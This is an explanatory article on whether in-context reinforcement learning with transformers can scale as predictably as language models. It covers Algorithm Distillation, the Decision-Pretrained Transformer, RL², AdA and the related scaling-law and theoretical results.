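# Can in-context reinforcement learning with sequence models scale like language models?

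## In-context reinforcement learning and what it would mean for it to scale

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by rewards. It usually learns by changing its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed while the network learns an unfamiliar task. The network, already trained on many other tasks, receives a record of its attempts at the new one as part of its input, and it performs better as the record grows. Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Language models improved so regularly with size and data that engineers could forecast the gains, and some researchers expect the same of in-context reinforcement learning.

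### The basic terms, with two slot machines

A player faces two slot machines. The left one pays a coin on 30% of pulls and the right one on 70%, but the player does not know this, and in the next room the odds may be reversed. Statisticians call this problem a two-armed bandit. Pulling a lever is an action, and the coin, or its absence, is the reward. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The slot machines have only one state because they never change, whereas in a maze the state would include the player's position. If the player sees only part of the state, that part is called an observation. One observation, the action that follows and the resulting reward make up a transition.

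A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given the state. "Always pull the right lever" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to choose. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, here ten pulls, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Each room, with its own odds, is a separate task.

An offline dataset is a record of someone else's earlier play, so a model that learns from it cannot try a different action to see what would have happened. A transformer predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence by comparing each position with earlier ones and giving most weight to the best matches. The tokens it can use when making a prediction are its context. This is the text so far for a language model and recent transitions for an agent, with the oldest transitions dropped once the context reaches its maximum length.

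### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A conventional algorithm would start with a network that picks levers at random. After each batch of pulls, it would adjust the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Eventually the network would learn to pull the right-hand lever. In a room with the odds reversed, it would keep pulling that lever until further weight updates corrected it.

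A network's weights could also hold a procedure: try each machine five times, then stay with whichever paid more, choosing at random if they tie. This network needs no weight updates, only a record of its past pulls and what they paid. It earns 5 coins on average in its first episode. It then picks the better machine about 90% of the time, so it averages about 6.6 coins in each later episode, against a ceiling of 7. These averages would be the same if the two machines' odds were swapped from the start. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) makes a similar distinction between "in-weights" and "in-context" learning, and treats any policy that depends on a long enough history as a learning algorithm.

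The rise from 5 coins to 6.6 is what Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call in-context improvement, meaning that performance goes up as information about the task accumulates in the context. One can test for it by freezing the model's weights, letting it play repeated episodes of a held-out task (one that its training did not include), and checking whether the return rises. In a cold start, the context is empty and the model has to gather its own experience. Laskin and colleagues ran their main evaluation this way. In a prompted test, the context already holds demonstrations of the task, and a model may do well by copying them even if it cannot learn from its own failures.

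A good score on held-out tasks does not by itself show that a transformer trained on trajectories is doing in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that the same policy may simply work on both the old and new tasks. Their decisive check pairs the same observation with two different contexts. The model's actions should shift in the direction the evidence implies, and the context with better evidence should lead to a higher return. For the slot machines, this means editing the record so that the coins came from the left lever and seeing whether the model changes levers.

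A model trained on only two kinds of room could pass even this check by working out which of the two it is in. With slot machines, that is nearly the same as learning the odds, but in richer tasks a model can recognise a familiar problem without being able to find a policy for an unfamiliar one.

### Two early systems that did not improve by trial and error

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) popularized the idea of treating control as sequence prediction. Its model reads a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go" (the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode) and learns to predict the recorded action. Ordinary offline methods instead estimate how much future reward each action will bring and choose accordingly. At test time, the user specifies a desired return, the model produces an action that fits a trajectory with that return, and the program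 subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. In a small demonstration on a graph, the model trained only on random walks, then generated shortest paths when given the highest return as its target.

This worked about as well as the specialised methods of the time. Trained on 1% of the transitions logged by an earlier game-playing agent, Decision Transformer was competitive with the leading offline method on three of four Atari games. Chen and colleagues also found that imitating only the best-scoring part of a dataset could often match it when data was plentiful, which suggests that the target return mostly selects among behaviours already in the data. A high target contains no information about which lever gives a reward in a new room. The model's context on Atari was 30 to 50 steps, too short to hold one episode, so the model could not compare one attempt with the next.

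*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to many domains at once with Gato, a single transformer with 1.18 billion parameters (weights). Gato was trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated locomotion and block stacking with a real robot arm, as well as on text and captioned images. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half the score of the expert that had produced its data. But the training data kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return, so it contained hardly any of the failed attempts that come before an agent masters a task. The sequences of observations and actions also left out rewards, which gave the model little in its context to support learning by trial and error.

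Reed and colleagues hoped that Gato would learn new tasks from a demonstration in its prompt. Its context of 1,024 tokens proved too small to hold an informative one, so for the four held-out tasks they instead fine-tuned the model, updating its weights on new demonstrations. On one of these tasks, Atari boxing, pretraining brought no benefit. They also compared three model sizes and found that larger models scored higher after the same number of training tokens. This comparison measured return on the training tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well larger models learn new ones, even though the curves resemble those of language models.

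Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure to improve either to training data that contains no learning, because it comes from finished experts, or to a context too short to show the learning. They tested the first explanation by training one model on expert trajectories and another on the full course of learning, with the same loss. The expert-trained model failed to explore and learn in context in most of their environments. Sequence prediction therefore doesn't prevent a model from improving in context, but it isn't enough on its own.

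### The language-model precedent

A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text: it is the average, over tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so long as data is ample:

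L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. The improvement is small but regular, and this regularity held over several orders of magnitude. A similar law with an exponent of 0.095 relates the loss to the amount of text. Such a fit is not guaranteed to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different ranges can have different slopes.

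Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a bigger network and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations. With that product fixed, the loss is lowest where a small proportional change in N gains exactly as much as the same change in D loses. If α and β are about equal, as they turned out to be, the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of the budget, and their ratio stays constant. The measured ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter: a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens.

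Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra computation into model size. To settle the disagreement, Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own prediction by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly all the other tests.

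The ratio has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count is used. The best ratio can vary, however. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), cites work in which better data lowered it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that 20 is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget; developers who want a small model that is cheap to run deliberately train at much higher ratios.

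### What a law for agents would have to relate

The list of inputs is longer for agents. Parameters carry over directly. Transitions replace text tokens, but the two units are hard to compare because one transition may take a single token or, with camera images, hundreds. By Reed and colleagues' figures, Gato processed about 520 billion tokens in training, or some 440 per parameter. Many of those tokens were image patches and joint readings that the model never had to predict, so comparing this ratio with 20 tokens per parameter means very little.

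A scaling law has to include the number of tasks separately from the number of transitions. A network trained on a billion pulls in one room learns which lever to pull there, but not to try both. The tasks also have to vary. A network trained in a million rooms, all with odds of 30% and 70%, could learn to settle on a lever after a handful of pulls, which would be far too early in a room with odds of 5% and 6%. In *Proposal*, an undated post about scaling laws for generalisation, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner argued that any such law needs an extra dimension for the complexity of the problem. They suggested measuring complexity through the size of the state space, the range of possible goals and the set of actions, but were unsure whether a clean law exists. One reader replied that a useful law would give the exchange rate between diversity of problems and number of samples, and asked how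 anyone would define diversity.

Context length is the last item on the list, because a network whose context holds only its last three pulls cannot compare ten arms. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) includes it for language models, fitting the performance of Llama-2 models on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation to training computation and context length together. Most of the gain came from the first few examples in the context. An agent probably can't count on improving that quickly, because it has to find its own examples.

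The outcome to predict is return on held-out tasks after adaptation, preferably from a cold start. Adaptation should be reported separately because a larger network may raise its average return just by doing better in the first episode, without learning any more over later ones. Averages across tasks can also mislead, because high returns on some tasks can hide failure on others. Meulemans and colleagues would therefore count a model as general only if it passes a set threshold on almost every test task.

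In-context agents would scale as language models do if a formula fitted to small training runs correctly predicted the return of a much larger run on unfamiliar tasks, once the model has had time to adapt. The formula's inputs would be the number of parameters, transitions and tasks, and the context length. A larger model beating a smaller one is weaker evidence, because it shows only that return improves with size, while the language-model result also predicted how much performance would improve.

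### Why a falling loss need not mean a rising return

The slot machines show the difficulty with tracking prediction loss instead, as language modellers do. Suppose a dataset holds 100-pull records from many rooms, by players who tried each lever five times in random order and then stayed with the better one. Three models of these players compare as follows.

| What the model does | Prediction loss | Coins per 100 pulls |
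|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at every pull | 0.693 | 50 |
| Reproduces the ten trial pulls and the long run on one lever, but chooses that lever by coin toss | 0.062 | 50 |
| Does the same, but chooses the lever that paid more | 0.056 | 64 |

All the coins come from the last 1% of the possible fall in loss, because only one pull in a hundred involves any learning. A large enough model may achieve that last 1% too, but returns would then stay flat over a wide range of model sizes before jumping, and nobody could forecast the jump from the smaller models' returns.

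Data from experts makes matters worse. If the recorded players already knew the odds, the best prediction after the first pull is always the same lever again. Predicting this gives a loss of 0.007, lower than any in the table, but a model acting on its own in a new room picks a lever at random, sticks to it and earns 50 coins. Another problem is that the loss measures predictions made after someone else's actions, whereas at test time the context fills with the model's own actions, including its mistakes. Moeini and colleagues report that methods that rely on expert demonstrations in pretraining often do markedly worse when their context contains mediocre play.

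Tracking return directly is also a problem because return may not change smoothly. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied conventional agents, which learn in their weights, in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted trends to small runs and checked them on runs with ten times the computation. Forecasts of average return were poor in Starpilot and very inaccurate in Craftax. Forecasts of Elo score, a rating used in chess, were much more accurate. The researchers calculated it by comparing agents' results on the same set of levels. With a hundred times the computation, the Elo forecast, expressed as a win rate, was still within about 11%.

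This is the best sign so far that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but Elo scores measure only how agents compare with one another, not how well they do a task. In Craftax, a smaller network also temporarily overtook a larger one as training budgets grew. Zheng and colleagues link this to agents that stopped fighting enemies once they had learned to enter the dungeon, and so needed less network capacity than if they had kept adding skills. The researchers doubt that one scaling law will cover all environments.

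### Four views

*Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, an early 2023 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, gave "not quite yet" as its verdict on such laws and named environments, generalisation and exploration as the real obstacles. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Researchers disagree about where such a principle might come from.

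Some researchers would scale up imitation by training models on more records of agents learning, as in Algorithm Distillation, or on more examples of the best action in each state, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Others think an agent has to train on reward across a huge range of simulated tasks, as DeepMind's AdA did. A third group would start from language models, which already adapt to what their context contains, and use that ability to make decisions. Sceptics reply that all these models mainly recognise which familiar kind of task they face, so scaling adds to the kinds of task they know without enabling them to learn new ones.

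Experiments can address much of the dispute. Unlike text, records of learning did not exist in bulk before anyone wanted to train on them, so it is uncertain whether anyone can make enough. It is also unclear whether one network can handle tasks whose observations and actions have nothing in common, and whether larger networks bring gains of a predictable size. Ten pulls in a bandit task fit easily in a model's context, but most tasks of interest need far longer exploration, and the model must still have access to what it found.

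## The case for scaling by imitating recorded learning

Language models train on a fixed body of text in which the next token is always known. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's data changes whenever its policy does, and nobody supplies the right action. But a finished run of reinforcement learning leaves a record of the learner's actions, each chosen in response to what had happened so far. The original learner has already done the exploring, so engineers who save enough of these records can train a network to predict the actions in them, much as they would train it to predict words.

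Laskin and colleagues hypothesize that imitation can turn any algorithm that produced a set of learning histories into a network that learns in context. Others value the approach for practical reasons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, credit supervised pretraining with "scalability and stability", though they think existing versions may struggle to learn from suboptimal play. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, chose the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as their basis for scaling up.

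### Algorithm Distillation, step by step

Algorithm Distillation starts with a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source, which learns by updating its weights. Researchers pick a task at random, train the source on it from scratch, and save every observation, action and reward until it has mastered the task. They repeat this for many tasks. Each saved run is called a learning history, and its order matters because it shows the source improving from the early episodes to the late ones.

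A transformer then learns to predict the source's actions by minimising

L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

Here θ denotes the transformer's weights, n indexes the histories, and t indexes the steps within each history. The source took action a_t after receiving observation o_t, and h_{t−1} is everything earlier in the same history. The loss is the same as a language model's, except that the transformer predicts actions instead of words. The history includes rewards as inputs, but the loss has no term for maximizing them.

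Any improvement therefore has to come from the data. Because the source keeps improving, its next action tends to come from a slightly better policy than the one that produced the preceding episodes. To predict that action accurately, a model must infer how well the source was playing and how its play was changing. Laskin and colleagues call what the model learns a policy improvement operator.

To imitate learning, a model needs a context that spans several episodes, but a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so Laskin and colleagues trained on excerpts of learning histories instead of whole ones. In a small grid world, the model needed two to four episodes of context to learn a near-optimal policy. It showed the first signs of learning with about one episode of context, which still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts.

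On a new task, the model starts with an empty context and fills it with its own transitions. If training worked, its first attempts serve as the opening of a learning history, which it continues as the source would have.

### The 2022 experiments

The simplest test was a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The model was trained to imitate the recorded learning of the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms it has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing, so a model that had only learned to prefer odd arms would have done badly. The distilled model did nearly as well as UCB. RL², a recurrent network trained directly on reward, learned bandits like those in its training but not the reversed ones.

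The other environments required navigation, and in each the agent could find its goal only through reward. Laskin and colleagues used the performance of RL² after a billion training steps as an approximate upper bound.

| Environment | Task | Recorded histories | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid in 20 steps, knowing only one's own position | 2,000 | Matched RL² |
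| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17 × 17 grid, with a single reward for reaching the goal | 2,000 | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door, in 50 steps | 2,000 | Matched RL² |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze from camera images in 50 steps | 4,000 | Within 13% of RL² |

These results differ in how much they show about unfamiliar tasks. Dark Room has only 81 squares on which to hide a goal, so 2,000 histories average about 25 per square. Key-to-Door has 6,561 combinations of key and door, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. The model was near-optimal on a test set made up mostly of new combinations, though their parts were familiar.

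The number of training tasks made a large difference. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not learn in context on the test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and the best models had trained on 1,212 and 2,424. These results came from a very small transformer, with four layers and an embedding of 64 numbers per token. Deeper and wider versions did better until they came close to the best possible return, after which any further benefit from size could not be measured in this environment.

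The distilled models also learned in far fewer episodes than their sources, partly because of how the data was recorded. In the grid worlds, the source ran 100 copies of the agent at once, all updating shared weights, and Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately. Each copy improved a lot per episode because the other 99 were learning too. They also tested a source that ran a single copy, recording 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 tasks and keeping every tenth episode. The model trained on these shortened histories still learned much faster than the source.

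That fits other researchers' finding, reported by Moeini and colleagues, that the trained agent improves faster when its training histories show faster improvement. But *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that skipping too many episodes makes in-context learning unstable, while skipping too few increases computation and can slow learning. Despite learning faster, the models ended with slightly lower scores than the source algorithms they imitated.

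*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that these experiments show in-context reinforcement learning. One suggestion in the discussion is that the model may copy its previous run whenever that run went well. Copying could account for some of the speed, but it is hard to explain another experiment by copying alone. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with episodes by partly trained agents, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert, and let the model continue in Dark Room. It kept improving until it was near-optimal, whereas a model trained only on expert play stayed at about the level of the episodes it started from.

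### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for data that shows an agent improving. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer has three parts: a query state s, a sample D of transitions from the same task, and a label a*, the best action in s. The transitions can come from random play. The loss is

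L(θ) = − E[ Σ_j log M_θ(a* | s, D_j) ]

where M_θ is the model's predicted probability, D_j contains the first j transitions of the sample, and E is the average over training examples. Summing over j trains the model to predict the best action from little evidence as well as from a lot.

Given a fixed sample of transitions, the model takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. It can also start with an empty context and collect its own transitions, drawing each action at random from its predicted probabilities. When the context holds little data, those probabilities are spread over several actions, so the model explores. They concentrate on fewer actions as the data accumulates. Lee and colleagues never trained the model to explore, yet on five-armed bandits it matched UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard exploration methods. Thompson sampling keeps a probability for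 each possible task, draws one task according to those probabilities, and takes the action that would be best in it.

In a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, Lee and colleagues held out 20 goals for testing. Given random transitions from episodes whose average return was 1.1, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer reached an average return of 61.5. If the sample included the goal, the model went straight there. Algorithm Distillation did worse from the same kind of sample. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training, which teaches it to produce a policy better than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also solved the held-out tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation when both started from an empty context, and it did better in Miniworld, where the agent has to find the right one of four coloured boxes from 25 × 25 pixel images.

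The labels require knowing the best action in every training task, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. To test how much this matters, they trained conventional agents on 80 Dark Room tasks for 1,000 episodes each, then used those agents' experience as context and their learned policies as labels. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on optimal labels, and still better than Algorithm Distillation trained on the same data. So approximate labels were good enough, at least in a task that a conventional agent can solve.

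Their most encouraging result for scaling came from linear bandits, in which each arm's payout depends on a few features that all the tasks share. The training contexts came from a Thompson sampler that ignored those features, but the model still learned to use them. It clearly outperformed the sampler and nearly matched LinUCB, a version of UCB that is given the features. A model trained this way can therefore learn faster than the algorithm that collected its data.

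### Why prediction averages over possible tasks

Both methods minimise the same kind of loss, and a short calculation gives the best prediction for each. Take all the training examples that share one context x, and let q(a) be the fraction of them with action a as the label. A model that assigns probabilities p(a) has an average loss of −Σ q(a) log p(a) on these examples, which is lowest when p equals q. A perfectly trained model therefore outputs P(a | x), the probability of the label given the context. Splitting this up by the task M that produced the example gives

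P(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

The first factor is the probability of task M given the context. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common M was in training times how likely M was to produce that context. The second factor is the probability of the label if the task is M. The prediction is thus an average of the label's probability under each task, weighted by how likely the task is given the context.

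Suppose training consists of two equally common bandits. Arm A pays with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while arm B pays with probability 0.5 in both. The best-action label is A in the first bandit and B in the second, so the predicted probability of A is just the probability of being in the first bandit. It starts at 0.5. After one win on A, it is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

and after two wins it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A win and a loss on A bring it back to 0.5. Pulling B never changes it, since B pays equally often in both bandits.

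A model that samples its actions from these probabilities is doing Thompson sampling, which can explore inefficiently. In this example, both arms have an average reward of 0.5 at the start, but only pulling A helps identify the bandit, so a good player would begin with A. The model instead chooses between them at random, so it wastes half of its first pulls on B. Training on best actions therefore produces reasonable exploration, but not necessarily the best.

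All of this describes a perfectly trained model, which real models only approximate. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that Decision-Pretrained Transformers trained on bandits consistently violated conditions that any exact average of this kind must satisfy.

### When the task drops out of the average

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) derive the same formula for Algorithm Distillation in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*. They conclude that the model first infers the task and then acts as the source would in that task. The formula is correct, but their interpretation holds only under certain conditions.

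Ma and colleagues define the source as a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Such a rule has no access to the task except through the history. If the model has the full history in its context, P(a | x, M) is therefore the same for every M, and the average runs over identical terms:

Σ_M P(M | x) · P(a | x) = P(a | x)

The correct prediction no longer depends on the task, and the best the model can do is copy the source. Suppose the source in the two-bandit example repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. After two wins on A, the correct prediction for A is 1, not 0.94. After a win and then a loss on A, it is 0, although the two bandits are equally likely at that point. The model doesn't need to estimate which bandit it is in. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it unsurprising that supervised pretraining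 produces a network that behaves like a reinforcement learning algorithm, because it was trained to do so.

Task inference matters again when the context is cut short. Imagine a source that pulls A twice and then settles on A only if both pulls paid. A model with both pulls in its context can predict the third action with certainty. If its context holds only the second pull, a win, it has to guess the outcome of the first. The first bandit now has probability 0.8, and there the first pull would have paid 80% of the time. The second has probability 0.2, and there it would have paid 20% of the time. The best prediction for A is therefore

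0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the task is back in the calculation, as a stand-in for the missing part of the record.

Ma and colleagues had models imitate UCB on bandits with 50 pulls, then a stretch of unrewarded distractor steps, then another 50 pulls. A model whose context was too short to reach back past the distractors had to explore all over again.

The records in Laskin and colleagues' grid-world experiments were incomplete for other reasons as well. One agent's history left out the experience of the 99 others that shared its weights, and keeping only every tenth episode removed most of what a source had learned from. An agent could therefore start heading for a goal it had never reached in the recorded episodes. The models probably combined copying how the source learns with inferring the task where the record had gaps.

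The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's training labels always depend on the task, because whoever supplied them knew the task. The label is A in one bandit and B in the other, regardless of the context, so the model can predict it only by working out which bandit produced the context.

Lee and colleagues' analysis also requires that whoever collects the context choose actions based only on what has been observed so far, a condition they call compliance. If the collector were given the answer and always pulled the better arm, a single pull of A would prove that A is better, even if that pull gave no reward. A model trained on such contexts would treat its own first choice as proof and never switch, the same failure that expert data causes in ordinary imitation.

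### What theory guarantees

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analysed both methods together. They start from a labeller, which may have access to the task or to the whole history, and define a target: the labeller's average action given only what the model has in its context. For Algorithm Distillation, the target is the source algorithm itself, and for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer it is Thompson sampling. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total reward of the trained model over T steps differs from the target's by at most

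c · T² · √R · ( √(log(𝒩T/δ) / n) + √ε )

Here c is a constant, n is the number of training histories, and 𝒩 is the number of meaningfully different algorithms the network could represent, which grows with the network's size. The error ε measures how far the network falls short of the target even with the best possible weights. The distribution ratio R measures how much the target's behaviour differs from that of the algorithm that collected the data.

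The result assumes that the histories are independent samples from the same distribution of tasks as the test, that each reward lies between −1 and 1, and that training finds the weights that fit the data best. It also assumes that the architecture can come close to the target. Lin and colleagues proved that transformers can do so for three standard algorithms by constructing suitable networks. LinUCB and Thompson sampling on linear bandits take a number of layers that grows roughly as √T. UCB-VI, which is for tasks with a small, finite set of states, takes 2H + 8 layers, where H is the length of an episode. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

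If ε is negligible, quadrupling the number of histories halves the bound, which resembles a scaling law. But the bound applies to the distance from the target, not from the best possible play. With Algorithm Distillation, a poor source therefore yields a poor model, however many histories are used. Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent might surpass its teacher by interacting with the environment during training.

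For Algorithm Distillation, R equals 1 because the source both collects the data and provides the actions to imitate. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, R can be very large. If the target chooses deterministically between two arms and the data comes from a policy that picks each arm with equal probability, R doubles with every pull and reaches 1,024 after ten. Adding histories from the target limits R. If they make up a tenth of the data, R cannot exceed 10. Experiments on five-armed bandits partly supported the theory. Models trained on more mismatched data did worse, but even one trained only on random pulls followed Thompson sampling closely for about 30 steps, which was better than the theory predicted.

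The bound is also far too loose to forecast how much data a model needs. For LinUCB, the logarithm of 𝒩 can grow as T^3.5. The bound would then require about T^6.5 histories to bring the imitation error down to the order of √T, the rate at which LinUCB's own exploration losses grow. For 200 pulls that is around 10^15 histories, even without the factors for the number of arms and features. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, an eight-layer transformer trained on 100,000 histories of 200 pulls came close to LinUCB. In a second experiment, a model trained on best-action labels matched Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts, and so did worse than UCB, which beat Thompson sampling on those bandits.

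Lee and colleagues prove a stronger result from stronger assumptions. If the model fits its training distribution exactly, the contexts are compliant, and the model also receives its own earlier states and actions from the current episode, then its behaviour is identical to posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to tasks with many states. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from optimal play over K episodes is then at most of the order of

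C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

up to logarithmic factors. Since this grows only as the square root of K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

The constant C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than in training. If a task was ten times rarer in training than in testing, the bound is ten times weaker. If a test task could not have occurred in training, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. Experiments beyond the training distribution have had mixed results. The model of Laskin and colleagues coped with reversed bandits, and that of Lee and colleagues coped with noisier rewards than it was trained on. However, Lin and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their transformers did not generalise well when the reward distribution shifted or the run was longer than in training.

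## The case for training on reward instead of imitation

A perfect imitator copies the weaknesses of whatever it imitates. A network trained to copy slot-machine players who try each lever five times before settling on one learns to do the same, even though better play is possible. If one lever always pays on 30% of pulls and the other on 70%, a coin from the right lever and a blank from the left are equally good evidence that the right lever is better. The player can pull whichever lever the evidence favours, choosing at random when the evidence is balanced, without learning any more slowly. This earns 6.1 coins on average in the first ten pulls and 6.8 in the next ten, compared with 5 and 6.6 for the recorded players. A network trained to earn coins could discover this rule even though the recorded players never follow it.

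Liu and colleagues tested whether models trained only on mediocre trajectories could outperform those trajectories on the same tasks. Their own model exceeded the best return in its data, but only when it included the part that learns from reward. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer never did. Its limit comes from the action labels rather than the context, since a Decision-Pretrained Transformer trained on best-action labels can beat the algorithm that collected its contexts. Those labels require someone to know the best actions, so for a task that nobody has solved, reward may be the only available training signal.

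### RL²: one return over many episodes

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, proposed using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network that is itself a learning algorithm. Training repeats the following steps. The program draws a task at random and lets the network play n episodes of it. At each step the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network is recurrent, which means that it carries a fixed-size memory from step to step. This memory survives the end of an episode, and the program wipes it only when a new task begins. After a batch of such tasks, the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase

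J(θ) = E[ Σ_k Σ_t γ^((k−1)T + t) · r_{k,t} ]

Here r_{k,t} is the reward at step t of episode k, T is the length of an episode, and E is the average over tasks and randomness. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

Exploration is worthwhile because the objective sums reward over episodes. An agent judged on one episode gains nothing from information that would only help in the next. When the objective covers all n episodes, a search that lowers reward in the first can still raise the total, and nobody has to specify how to search. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of work, describes learning at two speeds, with the memory changing at every step and the weights changing only after a whole group of episodes.

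On bandits with 50 arms and 10 pulls, the trained RL² network averaged a reward of 6.8, compared with 6.6 for UCB and 6.5 for the Gittins index, which is optimal when play continues forever and rewards are discounted. With 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. On randomly generated tasks with ten states, RL² beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes, but over 100 episodes it earned 1,914 while the best of them earned 1,974. Duan and colleagues conclude that the training problem gets harder as the learning process gets longer.

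They also trained the network to find a target in 3D mazes from camera images. On unseen mazes, successful runs took 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so the agent was using what it had found. Runs lengthened to about 43 steps in the third to fifth episodes, which went beyond the two it had trained on. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

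### AdA's tasks and curriculum

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) applied the RL² recipe on a much larger scale. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment that the agent sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a world (the terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and some production rules). A production rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. XLand 2.0 can hide all or part of a rule, so that the agent has to experiment.

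To build a game, the generator picks a goal and works backwards through one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects, and dead-end rules that can use up something essential and make the task unsolvable. More than 10^40 tasks are possible. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. The agent earns reward for as long as it satisfies the goal, so a faster solution earns more. In training, AdA had between one and six episodes on each task. It received the goal as an input, but no demonstrations at test time.

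Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of selecting them. No-op filtering runs the agent and a policy that does nothing ten times each on a candidate task. It keeps the task if the do-nothing policy scores low enough, the agent does not already succeed too often, and the scores differ enough. Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent predicts its future reward worst. It measures these errors in the last episode, because errors in earlier episodes may only reflect exploration. Both methods clearly beat random selection, and prioritised level replay did better when the agent had many episodes. Neither method selects for difficulty directly, but with both, the selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved.

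The main agent had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps. Its score on a held-out task is the reward in its last episode, divided by the reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA's score improved with more episodes on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people. AdA's median score rose with practice about as steeply as theirs, though it failed a few tasks that people could solve. One of these requires using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand.

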